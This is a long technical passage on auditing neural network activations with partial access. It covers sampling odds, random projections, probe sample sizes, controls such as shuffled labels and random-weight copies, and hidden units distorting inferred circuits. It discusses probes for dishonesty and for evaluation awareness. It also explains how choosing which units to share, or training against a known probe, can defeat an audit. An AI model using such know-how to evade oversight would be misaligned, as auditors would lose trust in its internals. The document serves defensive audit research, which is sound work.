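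Concentration also varies between kinds of model. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) found that most neurons in TabPFN, a model for tables of data, were not selective for any one medical diagnosis. The highest selectivity it reported was 0.73, where 1 means a neuron responds to a single concept. An auditor starting on a new model should assume neither that properties are concentrated nor that they are spread out.

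### The chance of missing a property

Suppose that k of a layer's N units carry a property and the other units contain no trace of it. If the auditor observes M units at random, the chance of missing all k is approximately

(1 − M/N)ᵏ

The exact value is slightly lower, because the auditor never draws the same unit twice. For a layer of 4,096 units, the chances are:

| Units that carry the property | 100 observed | 400 observed | 1,000 observed | 2,048 observed |
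|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% | 43% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 36% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 45 | 33% | 1% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

With 400 units, the auditor will almost certainly observe at least one of 45 relevant units, but will probably miss the relevant unit if there is only one. Asking for more units is an inefficient way to fix this, because the auditor would need 95% of the layer, or about 3,890 units, to reduce the chance of missing that unit to 5%.

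Observing one relevant unit may not be enough. On average, a sample of 400 contains only about four of the 45 relevant units, and each may be a noisy indicator of the property. Some properties can be detected only by observing several units together. If a property is present when exactly one of two units is active, observing either unit alone may reveal nothing about it, and the sample has about a 1% chance of including both.

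The percentages depend mainly on the share of units observed, so they also apply to a random tenth of the units in a much wider MLP. They matter more for the MLP than for the residual stream, where the first row is a worst case.

### Random units, chosen units, mixtures or a whole layer

Someone with full access could choose units by a criterion, such as how well each one predicts the property. In *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025), the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, for each task, and two selected units then did almost as well as all the units together on every task but one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the text that activates them and by what they add to the residual stream, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually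 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

Units chosen by a criterion may be informative only about what that criterion measured. For example, units selected for detecting harmful text may be useless for detecting deception. Chosen units are also a biased sample of the layer, so the usual estimates of dimensionality and similarity no longer apply to the layer as a whole.

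An auditor can use a random projection without knowing in advance where the property is. Instead of 400 units, the auditor receives 400 weighted sums of all 4,096 units, each with its own random weights, so no property can be located entirely in units left out of the data.

The protection costs signal. Suppose that one unit is higher for false statements than for true ones by four standard deviations, and that all units vary independently by the same amount. A probe that sees the unit would be right about 98% of the time. The 400 mixtures preserve, on average, a fraction 400/4,096 of the squared separation, so the separation itself shrinks by the square root of that fraction, to 1.25 standard deviations. The best linear probe would then be right about 73% of the time:

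| What the auditor receives | Numbers per prompt | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 400 random units | 400 | 98% with a chance of 10%, otherwise 50% |
| 400 units chosen for this property | 400 | 98% |
| 400 random mixtures | 400 | About 73% |
| The whole layer | 4,096 | 98% |

The comparison assumes enough labelled examples to find the best probe. If the difference between true and false statements were spread evenly over all the units, the mixtures and the random units would do equally well. When a property is concentrated in a few units, a random selection has a large chance of missing it, while mixtures always contain a weaker signal of it.

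The loss can be much smaller in practice. If the activations for these prompts vary in fewer than 400 directions, a linear probe on 400 random mixtures can match any linear probe on the whole layer. A participation ratio of 200 does not mean there are fewer than 400 directions, because the activations may also vary slightly in many others. If a few units vary far more than the rest, they dominate every mixture, so it helps to scale all units to the same variance before mixing.

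The experiments by Nanda and colleagues are a reason for caution about asking for random mixtures of units. In ResNet50, probes did significantly better on random units than on the same number of random mixtures. If the activations had been randomly oriented relative to the units, as the theory of random sampling assumes, the two should have done about equally well. The last layer of ResNet50 therefore seems to arrange information along individual units. Many units were useful for those tasks, so an auditor who asked for mixtures would have gotten worse probes in exchange for protection that wasn't needed. Mixtures also hide individual units, which makes them a poor choice for studying what particular neurons do.

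Asking for a whole layer avoids having to choose between these risks. It produces about ten times as much data per prompt as asking for 400 units, but the total is modest. All 4,096 units at all 50 token positions of 1,000 prompts come to about 205 million numbers, or roughly 410 megabytes at two bytes each.

### What a complete layer determines

In a standard transformer, later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream. An auditor with the full residual stream after layer 16 at every token position, and the weights of the later layers, could therefore calculate every later activation and the logits for that prompt, which no sample of the stream would allow.

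With only some of the units, this calculation fails at the first step. Each part of a layer begins by rescaling the vector by its overall size, which depends on all 4,096 units. It then multiplies the rescaled vector by matrices of weights. For any such matrix W, one can split the product into observed and unobserved units:

Wh = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂

An auditor who can read 400 units knows h₁ but not h₂, which contains the other 3,696 values. Two prompts could produce the same h₁ but different answers.

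The auditor needs every position for a similar reason. Attention at the last token reads from the vectors at earlier tokens, so the last token's vector at layer 16 doesn't alone determine what the next layer will add to it. Having every MLP neuron in one layer isn't enough either, because the residual stream also carries what earlier layers and attention have added.

Having the whole residual stream at a layer makes a negative result easier to interpret, even without the weights. If a probe fails on 400 units, the property may be in the others, but missing units cannot explain a failure on the whole stream at every position. In that case, the model may represent the property in a form that a linear probe cannot decode, or compute it in a later layer.

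### Which layer and which positions

No single layer is best for every property. Keller and Eisenmann describe a linear classifier from Bürger and colleagues that separated true from false statements well in the early to middle layers, but less well in later ones. Using layer 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B, it judged unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy. In Okamoto and Sarti's dialogues, the probe for a partner's expertise also did best in early layers, although the information had its effect mainly in later ones. An auditor should therefore start in the first half of the model to detect a property, but also needs later layers to find out whether the model uses it.

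A common approach is to try every layer. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a separate linear probe at each layer to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. It selects the probe that does best on one set of questions and tests it on another. The second set is necessary because the best of 32 scores tends to be partly due to luck.

Auditors may not need every layer. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) examined layers 32 to 64 of OLMo-2, an open language model, and found that most of their activations were largely redundant with one another. This favours requesting layers that are spaced apart over adjacent ones. But the redundancy is only approximate, and a small difference between two layers may come from the step that computes the property the auditor is looking for.

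If the right layer is unknown, an auditor could first ask for 400 random units from every fourth layer. In a 32-layer model, this gives 3,200 numbers per token position, fewer than one complete layer. The auditor could then request the full residual stream at the layer where the probe does best, and at one or two later layers. The random sample would find properties spread over many units, but could miss a property concentrated in a few units, even after sampling several layers. Asking for random mixtures of units in the first step would reduce that risk.

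The choice of token position can matter as much. The last token of the prompt is a natural place to look because the model predicts the next token there, and *LUMOS* uses the last token of each question and answer. But attention may not yet have moved the relevant information to that position. In a calendar question, for example, information about the month may still be only at the month's own token. Prompts also differ in length, so the auditor should request positions by role, such as the name of the month or the end of the question, rather than by a fixed number.

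### When the developer chooses the units

The miss probabilities hold only if the auditor receives a random sample of units. If 45 units carry a property, a random sample of 400, a tenth of the layer, misses all of them about 1% of the time. If the developer chooses the 400 units, it can leave out all 45 every time, so the sample's size gives no assurance.

The redundancy results do not close this gap. Nanda and colleagues found that most random subsets perform alike, but when they kept only the principal components with the least variance, the probe did much worse than with the same number of random units. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) shows that which directions are missing also matters in models that match images with text. Removing certain directions it had identified as noise did not affect the models' accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions generally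 lowered it.

A developer can mislead an audit without intending to. It may first leave out units that contain commercially sensitive information, and those may also be the units that matter to the audit. Random mixtures of units don't prevent this if the developer chooses the weights, because it could give some units a weight of zero.

If a probe decodes a property from a subset of units, using genuine activations on new prompts, those units contain information about the property no matter who selected them. But a failure to find the property is evidence about the other 3,696 units only if the subset was selected by the auditor or by a random process that the developer cannot influence.

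## How many labelled examples a probe needs, and how to read its result

An auditor with 400 units and 200 labelled prompts can almost always find weights that classify all 200 prompts correctly, even if the labels are random, because there are more weights than prompts. A probe's accuracy on its training prompts is therefore almost useless as evidence. The auditor needs separate labelled examples for training and testing, and when the property is rare, testing often requires more examples than training.

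### Training and testing a probe

The auditor first has to define the property precisely enough to label examples consistently. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and discarded texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. Discarding these texts makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, which includes unclear cases.

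The labels must also separate the property from others that tend to accompany it. A probe for dishonesty could learn to detect wrong answers instead. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) avoided this by using only questions the model had answered correctly in a neutral setting, before another prompt pressured it to lie.

Training then chooses the probe's weights w and offset b. The version in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* minimises

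−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ) + α‖w‖²

where n is the number of examples and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The second term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A larger α makes the probe rely less on accidental patterns in a few examples, but if α is too large, the probe also loses real ones.

The auditor should choose α, the layer and the token positions without looking at the test examples. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, selects the layer using only the training data. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of combining token positions. Probes that used only the last token did consistently badly, and those that used every token did best.

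Most papers report the result as an AUC (or AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe with a high AUC may still have no useful threshold. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using texts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including doctor–patient dialogues and records of tool use. The average AUC was above 0.91, but at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, that probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones in 10,000 conversations.

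A threshold can also fail when the data change. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether models represent the difference between an evaluation and ordinary use. They set the threshold with two benchmarks and real user chats, then applied it to a third benchmark and other chats. In the middle layers of the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, scores averaged over all tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 on the new data. The scores still separated the two classes, but in the opposite direction, so accuracy was worse than guessing.

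### What determines the number of examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of how many examples a simple classifier needs. The classifier averages m examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the main terms of its error. Suppose that both classes vary equally, and that this variation does not point along the line between their centres. The terms then reduce to

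SNR ≈ ½ s² √(D m)

Here s² is the squared distance between the class centres, divided by the variance within a class, and D is the participation ratio of that variance. The error rate is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than SNR standard deviations above its mean.

If s² is 0.1 and D is 200, the error is about 24% with one example per class, 6% with five, and below 0.1% with 20. If s² is half as large, the classifier needs four times as many examples for the same error.

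Higher dimensionality within the classes reduces the number of examples needed. Each class average contains random error from the particular examples chosen. When this error is spread over many directions, a new input is less likely to vary along it.

If activations within a class vary partly along the line between the centres, the formula gains a term that does not shrink with m, so collecting more examples eventually stops helping this classifier. This can happen when familiar wording shifts activations in much the same way as truth does. A regularised linear probe can choose a direction that avoids some of this variation, but it needs enough examples to learn which directions the variation takes.

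Li and colleagues found that the theory agreed well with measured errors in ResNet50 and in monkey visual cortex. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (2025) found the same for human visual cortex, with five examples per concept. All of this evidence concerns images, so for a language model the formula is more useful for identifying what affects the number of examples needed than for predicting that number.

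An auditor who observes fewer units needs more examples, even when the property is spread evenly over the layer. Random sampling leaves s² about the same on average but lowers the participation ratio. By the formula of Chun and colleagues, a true ratio of 200 falls to about 133 with 400 units and to 67 with 100. Since the error depends on D times m, the auditor would need about 1.5 times as many examples with 400 units and three times as many with 100. If the sample misses every unit that carries the property, more examples won't help.

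Language-model probes often work with tens or hundreds of examples. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model needs an external tool. Across six models, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 examples and from 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. Changing the regularisation penalty a thousandfold made little difference. Finer distinctions can be harder to detect. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe sorting texts into ten emotions was right 58.7% of the time with 80 examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320.

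### When there are very few positive examples

An auditor looking for rare misconduct may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only a handful of misconduct. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the extra normal examples help. They trained probes to detect spam or dishonesty, using 1 to 10 positive examples and a larger set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They compared these with probes trained on equal numbers of each class. The spam probes used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, and the dishonesty probes used layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B.

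For the five best probes, the extra negative examples raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. The spam probes, which were trained on emails, lost most of this advantage on text messages. There, with 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points.

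They also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 types of probe. Performance generally fell when synthetic examples brought the total to 10 or 20 times the original number, perhaps because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style.

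These results support using every available negative example, but are weaker evidence that a few positives are enough for an audit. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried only one layer in each model, and spam is an easy concept for a language model. Their test sets also contained as many positives as negatives. An auditor with five known cases of deception can train a similar probe but has too few positives to test it nearly as well.

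### Covering the different kinds of case

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect three properties: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 datasets, each containing a different kind of case. For instruction-following, one dataset contained unjustified refusals, and another contained replies that contradicted a document the user supplied.

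Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test cases, the median was only 7 to 11 for all three properties, and each kind was about equally easy to learn.

The difference came from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on the other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of synthetic high-stakes conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instructions, so probes for instructions needed separate examples of nearly every kind of failure.

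An auditor can use this to plan a training set. If there are K kinds of case, and T is the average AUC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed set must be larger than a set of a single kind by a factor of

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For five kinds of deception and a T of 0.85, R is 2.2, so if one kind needs 10 examples to get half of the improvement, the mixture needs about 22. In Checkervarty's tests, properties with a median of 22 were close to their best scores at about 80 examples. The estimate of R was within a factor of two of the measured value in 20 of 27 comparisons, which is accurate enough to choose between dozens and hundreds of examples.

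The examples should also come from the setting where the auditor will use the probe. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes significantly by adding just 32 examples from the target setting to their synthetic data.

### Checks for a misleading probe

A probe can do well on new examples without revealing anything that the model has computed. The main safeguard is to compare it with classifiers that should fail, or that have no access to the trained model's activations. *From Encoding to Generation* reports several such comparisons for its emotion probe:

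| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing among ten emotions | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial token vectors, before any layer | 54.5% |
| Classifier using only the words in the text | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Shuffling the training labels removes any real connection between activations and labels. If a probe trained this way still beats guessing on the test set, the procedure has a flaw, such as copies of the same text in the training and test sets. The emotion probe passed this check, but the words alone account for most of its success. The activations therefore added 9 percentage points, rather than 54, to what the auditor could learn from the text.

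Another check is to compare the probe with random directions. If the texts in one class are much longer, for example, almost any direction in the activations may separate the two classes. Heidari and colleagues replaced their evaluation probes with random directions and got AUCs near 0.5 at every layer of all six models, compared with more than 0.7 for the real probes at their best layers. This rules out a difference along most directions, but the probes could still be detecting a difference in wording between benchmark questions and user chats.

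Comparing a model with untrained copies of itself is a stricter test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this test to probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Random layers can preserve much of the information in the words they receive, so the probes' success was not evidence that training had taught BERT to represent sentiment.

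If B is the number of random copies, the p-value for this test is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies of the model with random weights are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. An outside auditor would need the model's architecture to make these copies. Alternatively, the auditor could ask the developer to run the prompts through them, which the developer could do without sharing the trained weights.

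A text classifier is the easiest baseline to run because it needs no access to the model's internals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about those internals only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common class. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared its probes with the best of several text classifiers, which were based on single words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters and text length.

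The advantage of using activations over text alone varies a lot. For Gemma-3-12B, a word-based classifier in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUC for sentiment was 0.83 using words and 0.97 using a method based on activations, which could handle phrases such as "not bad". *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe texts that a safety classifier had missed. In all six comparisons, the probes caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of these texts than classifiers based on word and character patterns did.

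The auditor can also look for individual words that mislead the probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

Finally, the auditor should check whether the probe gives the same verdict on the same example when the model runs on a different computer setup. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports that changing the numerical precision or the number of inputs processed together altered only 0.076% of verdicts at the end of the prompt. By the twentieth generated token, these changes altered 2.8% of verdicts, but overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

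Most of the verdict changes occurred because rounding differences led the model to write different text. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the recorded tokens differed between runs, compared with 0.15% when they matched. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by saving the generated text and computing activations from it each time.

### What a test without errors can establish

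Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on 300 harmless conversations. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 harmless cases, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a false alarm. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would still have 1,000 false alarms a day.

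The same calculation applies to missed detections, but the number that matters is then the number of true cases:

| Cases tested, with no errors | Highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If only five true cases exist and the probe catches all of them, it might still miss up to 45% of such cases. If it catches four, that limit rises to 66%. Adding thousands of harmless conversations to the test would not lower either figure. If three of the five cases were used for training, only two would be left for the test, and catching both would show only that the probe misses no more than 78%.

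The limits assume that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as the cases the auditor cares about. Fifty rewordings of five real cases are not 50 independent cases. The auditor should also choose the probe, its layer and its threshold before running the test.

### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe succeeds on 400 units and passes the checks above, those units contain the information, whatever the missing units contain. A failed probe is much harder to interpret, because the information may be in the missing units, in another layer or at another token position. In the middle layers of Nemotron, for example, Heidari and colleagues found almost nothing at the last token of the prompt that separated evaluations from ordinary use, but averaging over all tokens did separate them.

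A probe may also score poorly because of its training examples. When Checkervarty gave the text-writing models only a general description of the instruction property, the resulting probes had an average AUC of 0.71 with 590 examples. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on examples from the test datasets, so the activations did contain the information.

A linear probe can also miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly. If the twelve months lie evenly around a circle in calendar order, a linear probe can separate the first half of the year from the second. But odd and even months alternate around the circle, so no straight line classifies more than seven of the twelve correctly. A more flexible probe could separate them, but it would need more labelled examples and stricter controls because it fits accidental patterns more easily.

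A probe can also fail because the test set is small. If a probe is right 60% of the time and the auditor tests it on 100 examples, half of them positive, there is nearly a four in ten chance that it won't beat random guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

A negative result is more informative if the auditor also runs the same procedure on a property the layer is known to represent, preferably one about as subtle as the target. If a probe finds that property with the same units and number of examples, the procedure is less likely to have a general fault. The auditor can then report that a linear probe trained on a given number of examples did not find the target property in these units at this layer. This finding applies only to the version of the model tested, since training against a known probe may change what the model represents.

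## Inferring how a computation is done when part of it is unseen

A single missing unit can make an inference about mechanism wrong. Suppose a network contains a unit C that the observer cannot see. C passes its value to unit A, which takes it on one step later. C also passes its value to another unseen unit, D, which passes it on to unit B a step after that:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
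| C (unseen) | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| D (unseen) | – | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| A | – | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| B | – | – | 2 | 7 | 4 |

B always equals the previous value of A, but only because both depend on C, which is hidden. B's input comes from D, so B still goes 2, 7, 4 when someone holds A at zero. An observer who records only A and B can predict B without error and would naturally, but wrongly, infer that A drives B.

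Recording for longer, or recording C as well, would not expose the mistake, because a chain from C to A to B would produce exactly the same numbers. To detect it, the observer has to change A or know from the wiring that A has no connection to B.

### Two circuits that look alike at 5% coverage

Neuroscientists often train an artificial recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another over time, to reproduce brain recordings. They then analyse the network in place of the brain. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

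They began with two circuits of 500 units that each kept a running total of an input signal, as an animal might when it weighs evidence. Both followed the equation

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where z is the activity of the units, J contains the connections between them, u is the input and b determines how the input enters. Without connections, each unit's activity would fade over a time τ, so the connections have to preserve the total.

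A line attractor preserves the total with one pattern of activity that excites itself just enough to cancel its fading. The circuit can stay almost anywhere along a line in activity space, and its position on the line represents the total. A pattern with eigenvalue λ fades over a time τ/(1 − λ), so it lasts a very long time when λ is close to 1. In the simulation, one eigenvalue was 0.999 and the rest were 0.2, which gives fading times of 1,000τ and 1.25τ.

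A feedforward chain passes the signal from one activity pattern to the next. No pattern excites itself, so every eigenvalue is 0 and every fading time is τ. The circuit holds the signal only while it travels down the chain. Each pattern involved many units, so the chain was not apparent from the activity of individual units.

Qian and colleagues recorded 25 units (5%) in each circuit and fitted a linear model to each recording. The models had five latent dimensions, unobserved variables that generate the recorded activity, and reproduced both recordings very well. The researchers then calculated a score that an earlier study had used to identify a line attractor in the brain. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest fading time to the next longest, and a score above 1 counts as evidence of a line attractor.

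| Circuit | Score from the true connections | Score from the fit to 5% of units |
|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | 9.6 | Above 6 |
| Feedforward chain | 0 | Above 6 |

A score of 6 means that the slowest pattern lasts 64 times as long as the next slowest. The line attractor has such a pattern and the chain does not, although the fit underestimated how long the line attractor's pattern lasts.

The error arises because five variables that each fade over a time τ cannot form a long chain, so the model can reproduce a long memory only by giving one pattern a large eigenvalue. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of latent dimensions that explains most of the variance, which makes this error more likely. For these two circuits, that rule would select at most two dimensions.

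### How unseen units change the fitted connections

Qian and colleagues also worked out which connections a fit would find in a linear circuit driven by random noise, given an extremely long recording. Let S be the covariance matrix of the whole circuit's activity, including the unseen units, and let the subscript o mark the observed units. The fitted connections are

Ĵ = (JS)ₒₒ (Sₒₒ + ρI)⁻¹

where ρ is the strength of regularisation. If the observer sees every unit and ρ is close to zero, Ĵ equals the true J. If some units, marked u, are unseen, multiplying out the product gives

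Ĵ = Jₒₒ + Jₒᵤ Sᵤₒ Sₒₒ⁻¹

The first term contains the true connections between observed units. The second is the error, which is the connections from unseen to observed units multiplied by how strongly observed activity predicts unseen activity. The error is zero if the unseen units do not drive the observed ones, or if the two groups' activity is unrelated.

The same formula applies to circuits that run in discrete steps, such as the one in the opening example. There, the true connection from A to B is 0, the connection from D to B is 1, and D always equals A, so the fitted connection from A to B is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

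This error also occurs in symmetric circuits, where any two units influence each other equally, but there it cannot create a slow pattern that the circuit lacks. Each pattern in such a circuit excites only itself, and with noise of unit strength its variance is 1/(1 − λ), where λ is its eigenvalue. Slow patterns have λ near 1 and so have large variance. The formula simplifies to Ĵ = I − Sₒₒ⁻¹, and leaving out units cannot raise the largest variance in the data, so no fitted eigenvalue can exceed the largest true one. Qian and colleagues proved a similar limit for the broader class of circuits whose patterns do not drive one another. They also showed that a fit can recover a nearly perfect line attractor from a small sample of units if its slow pattern is spread over many units.

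In a feedforward chain, variance can build up from one stage to the next even though no pattern excites itself. Suppose each stage is a single unit and the observer sees only the last 25. The first observed unit receives its input from an unseen neighbour. If the chain is long, the neighbour's activity is almost the same as that unit's own, so the fit gives the unit a connection of strength 1 to itself. As the unseen part of the chain grows, the largest fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a line attractor.

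Circuits with low-rank connections, which are popular models of the cortex, led to the same mistake. With 5% of units observed, the fitted model had a line attractor for one such circuit and a plane attractor for another, although neither circuit had any slow pattern. For nonlinear circuits, the fitted models sometimes had repeating cycles or extra resting states that the real circuits lacked. Four fitting methods all got the structure wrong, and adding hidden units to the fitted network did not fix this.

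These simulations show that a close fit to a small sample is weak evidence for a line attractor, because a feedforward chain can produce an equally close fit. They do not rule out the line attractors reported in real brains.

### Direct and indirect influence

In the opening example A has no effect on B, but hidden units also distort measured connections where one neuron does affect another. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate formula in which the measured influence between two recorded neurons equals the direct connection plus a contribution from every path between them through hidden neurons. Each contribution is the product of the connections along the path and the responsiveness of each hidden neuron on it.

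Suppose neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. An experimenter who can't see neuron 3 measures a single influence of neuron 1 on neuron 2 that combines direct excitation with indirect inhibition. Brinkman and colleagues showed that a different circuit with a fourth neuron produces nearly the same measured influence, so the experimenter cannot infer a unique circuit from it.

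The distortion is larger when connections are stronger. In a network of N neurons, two observed neurons can be linked by up to about N paths that each pass through one hidden neuron. If connections have random signs and a typical strength of J, these paths add up to about √N × J². If J is about 1/√N, the total is about as large as a direct connection. If J is only about 1/N, the total is smaller than a direct connection by a factor of √N, or about 3% of it in a network of 1,000 neurons. Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments that found connection strengths of about 1/√N.

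They also simulated a network of 1,000 neurons and computed the influences that an experimenter would measure between three of them. Some pairs without a direct connection appeared to have one. In another pair, a purely excitatory connection appeared to excite at some delays and inhibit at others.

Stimulating a neuron in this network would change the others, so an intervention would correctly show that the neuron influences them, but not by what route. An auditor who changes a unit in layer 10 of a language model and sees a change in layer 20 has measured the combined effect of all the paths from that unit to layer 20, including those through unobserved units.

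### Recovering a state without recovering its dynamics

A model can track a hidden quantity accurately and still have the wrong rule for how that quantity changes. Zang, Hao and Cai tested this in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (September 2026), using the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 to explain electrical impulses in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations include three variables for the opening and closing of gates in the cell membrane. The researchers trained models on simulated current and voltage alone, then fitted a decoder, much like a probe, to recover the gate variables from each model's internal state.

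They scored the results with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. In simulations where the experimenter controls the voltage, the decoder recovered the fastest gate variable, m, with an average R² of at least 0.992. They then calculated how fast the decoded m changed under each model's own rule and compared this with the rate given by the true equations. The average R² was only between 0.11 and 0.30, depending on the number of latent dimensions. Two sets of known-correct coordinates scored 0.970 and 0.995 on the same test, so the test could detect the right dynamics.

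Part of the gap arises because m changes quickly. In the true equations, an error e in m produces an error of e/τ in its rate of change. If τ is 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in m becomes an error of 0.1 per millisecond. The model's own rule adds another error, which can cancel or reinforce this one. The high decoding score is also less impressive than it looks, because the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976.

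Likewise, a probe that tracks a running count across the tokens of a text does not show how a language model updates the count.

### Several explanations with everything visible

Some ambiguity about mechanisms remains even with full access. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that could carry a signal from input to output.

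Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. The researchers also found several consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then started with two different candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. Each algorithm passed every intervention test in more than one set of neurons, so perfect scores on these tests did not establish which algorithm the network uses.

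In larger models, circuits that look different may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. The researchers used common words in some tests and rarer ones in others. To find circuits, they used an automated search that removes connections one by one if they have little effect on the output. They ran it three times on each model in each of five frequency conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

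The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy them in different ways. Connections found only for one frequency band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits, so the search itself caused much of the variation.

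To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and in those six the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. This makes the method's negative result for copying fairly convincing, although the result does not rule out differences between token positions or within a component.

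They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only those the search selected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (November 2026) examined smaller groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz then took the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run where the question was only who the main character is, and copied them into the run on the full question. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is Simba in the example. Copying the activations of 12 random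 neurons never had this effect.

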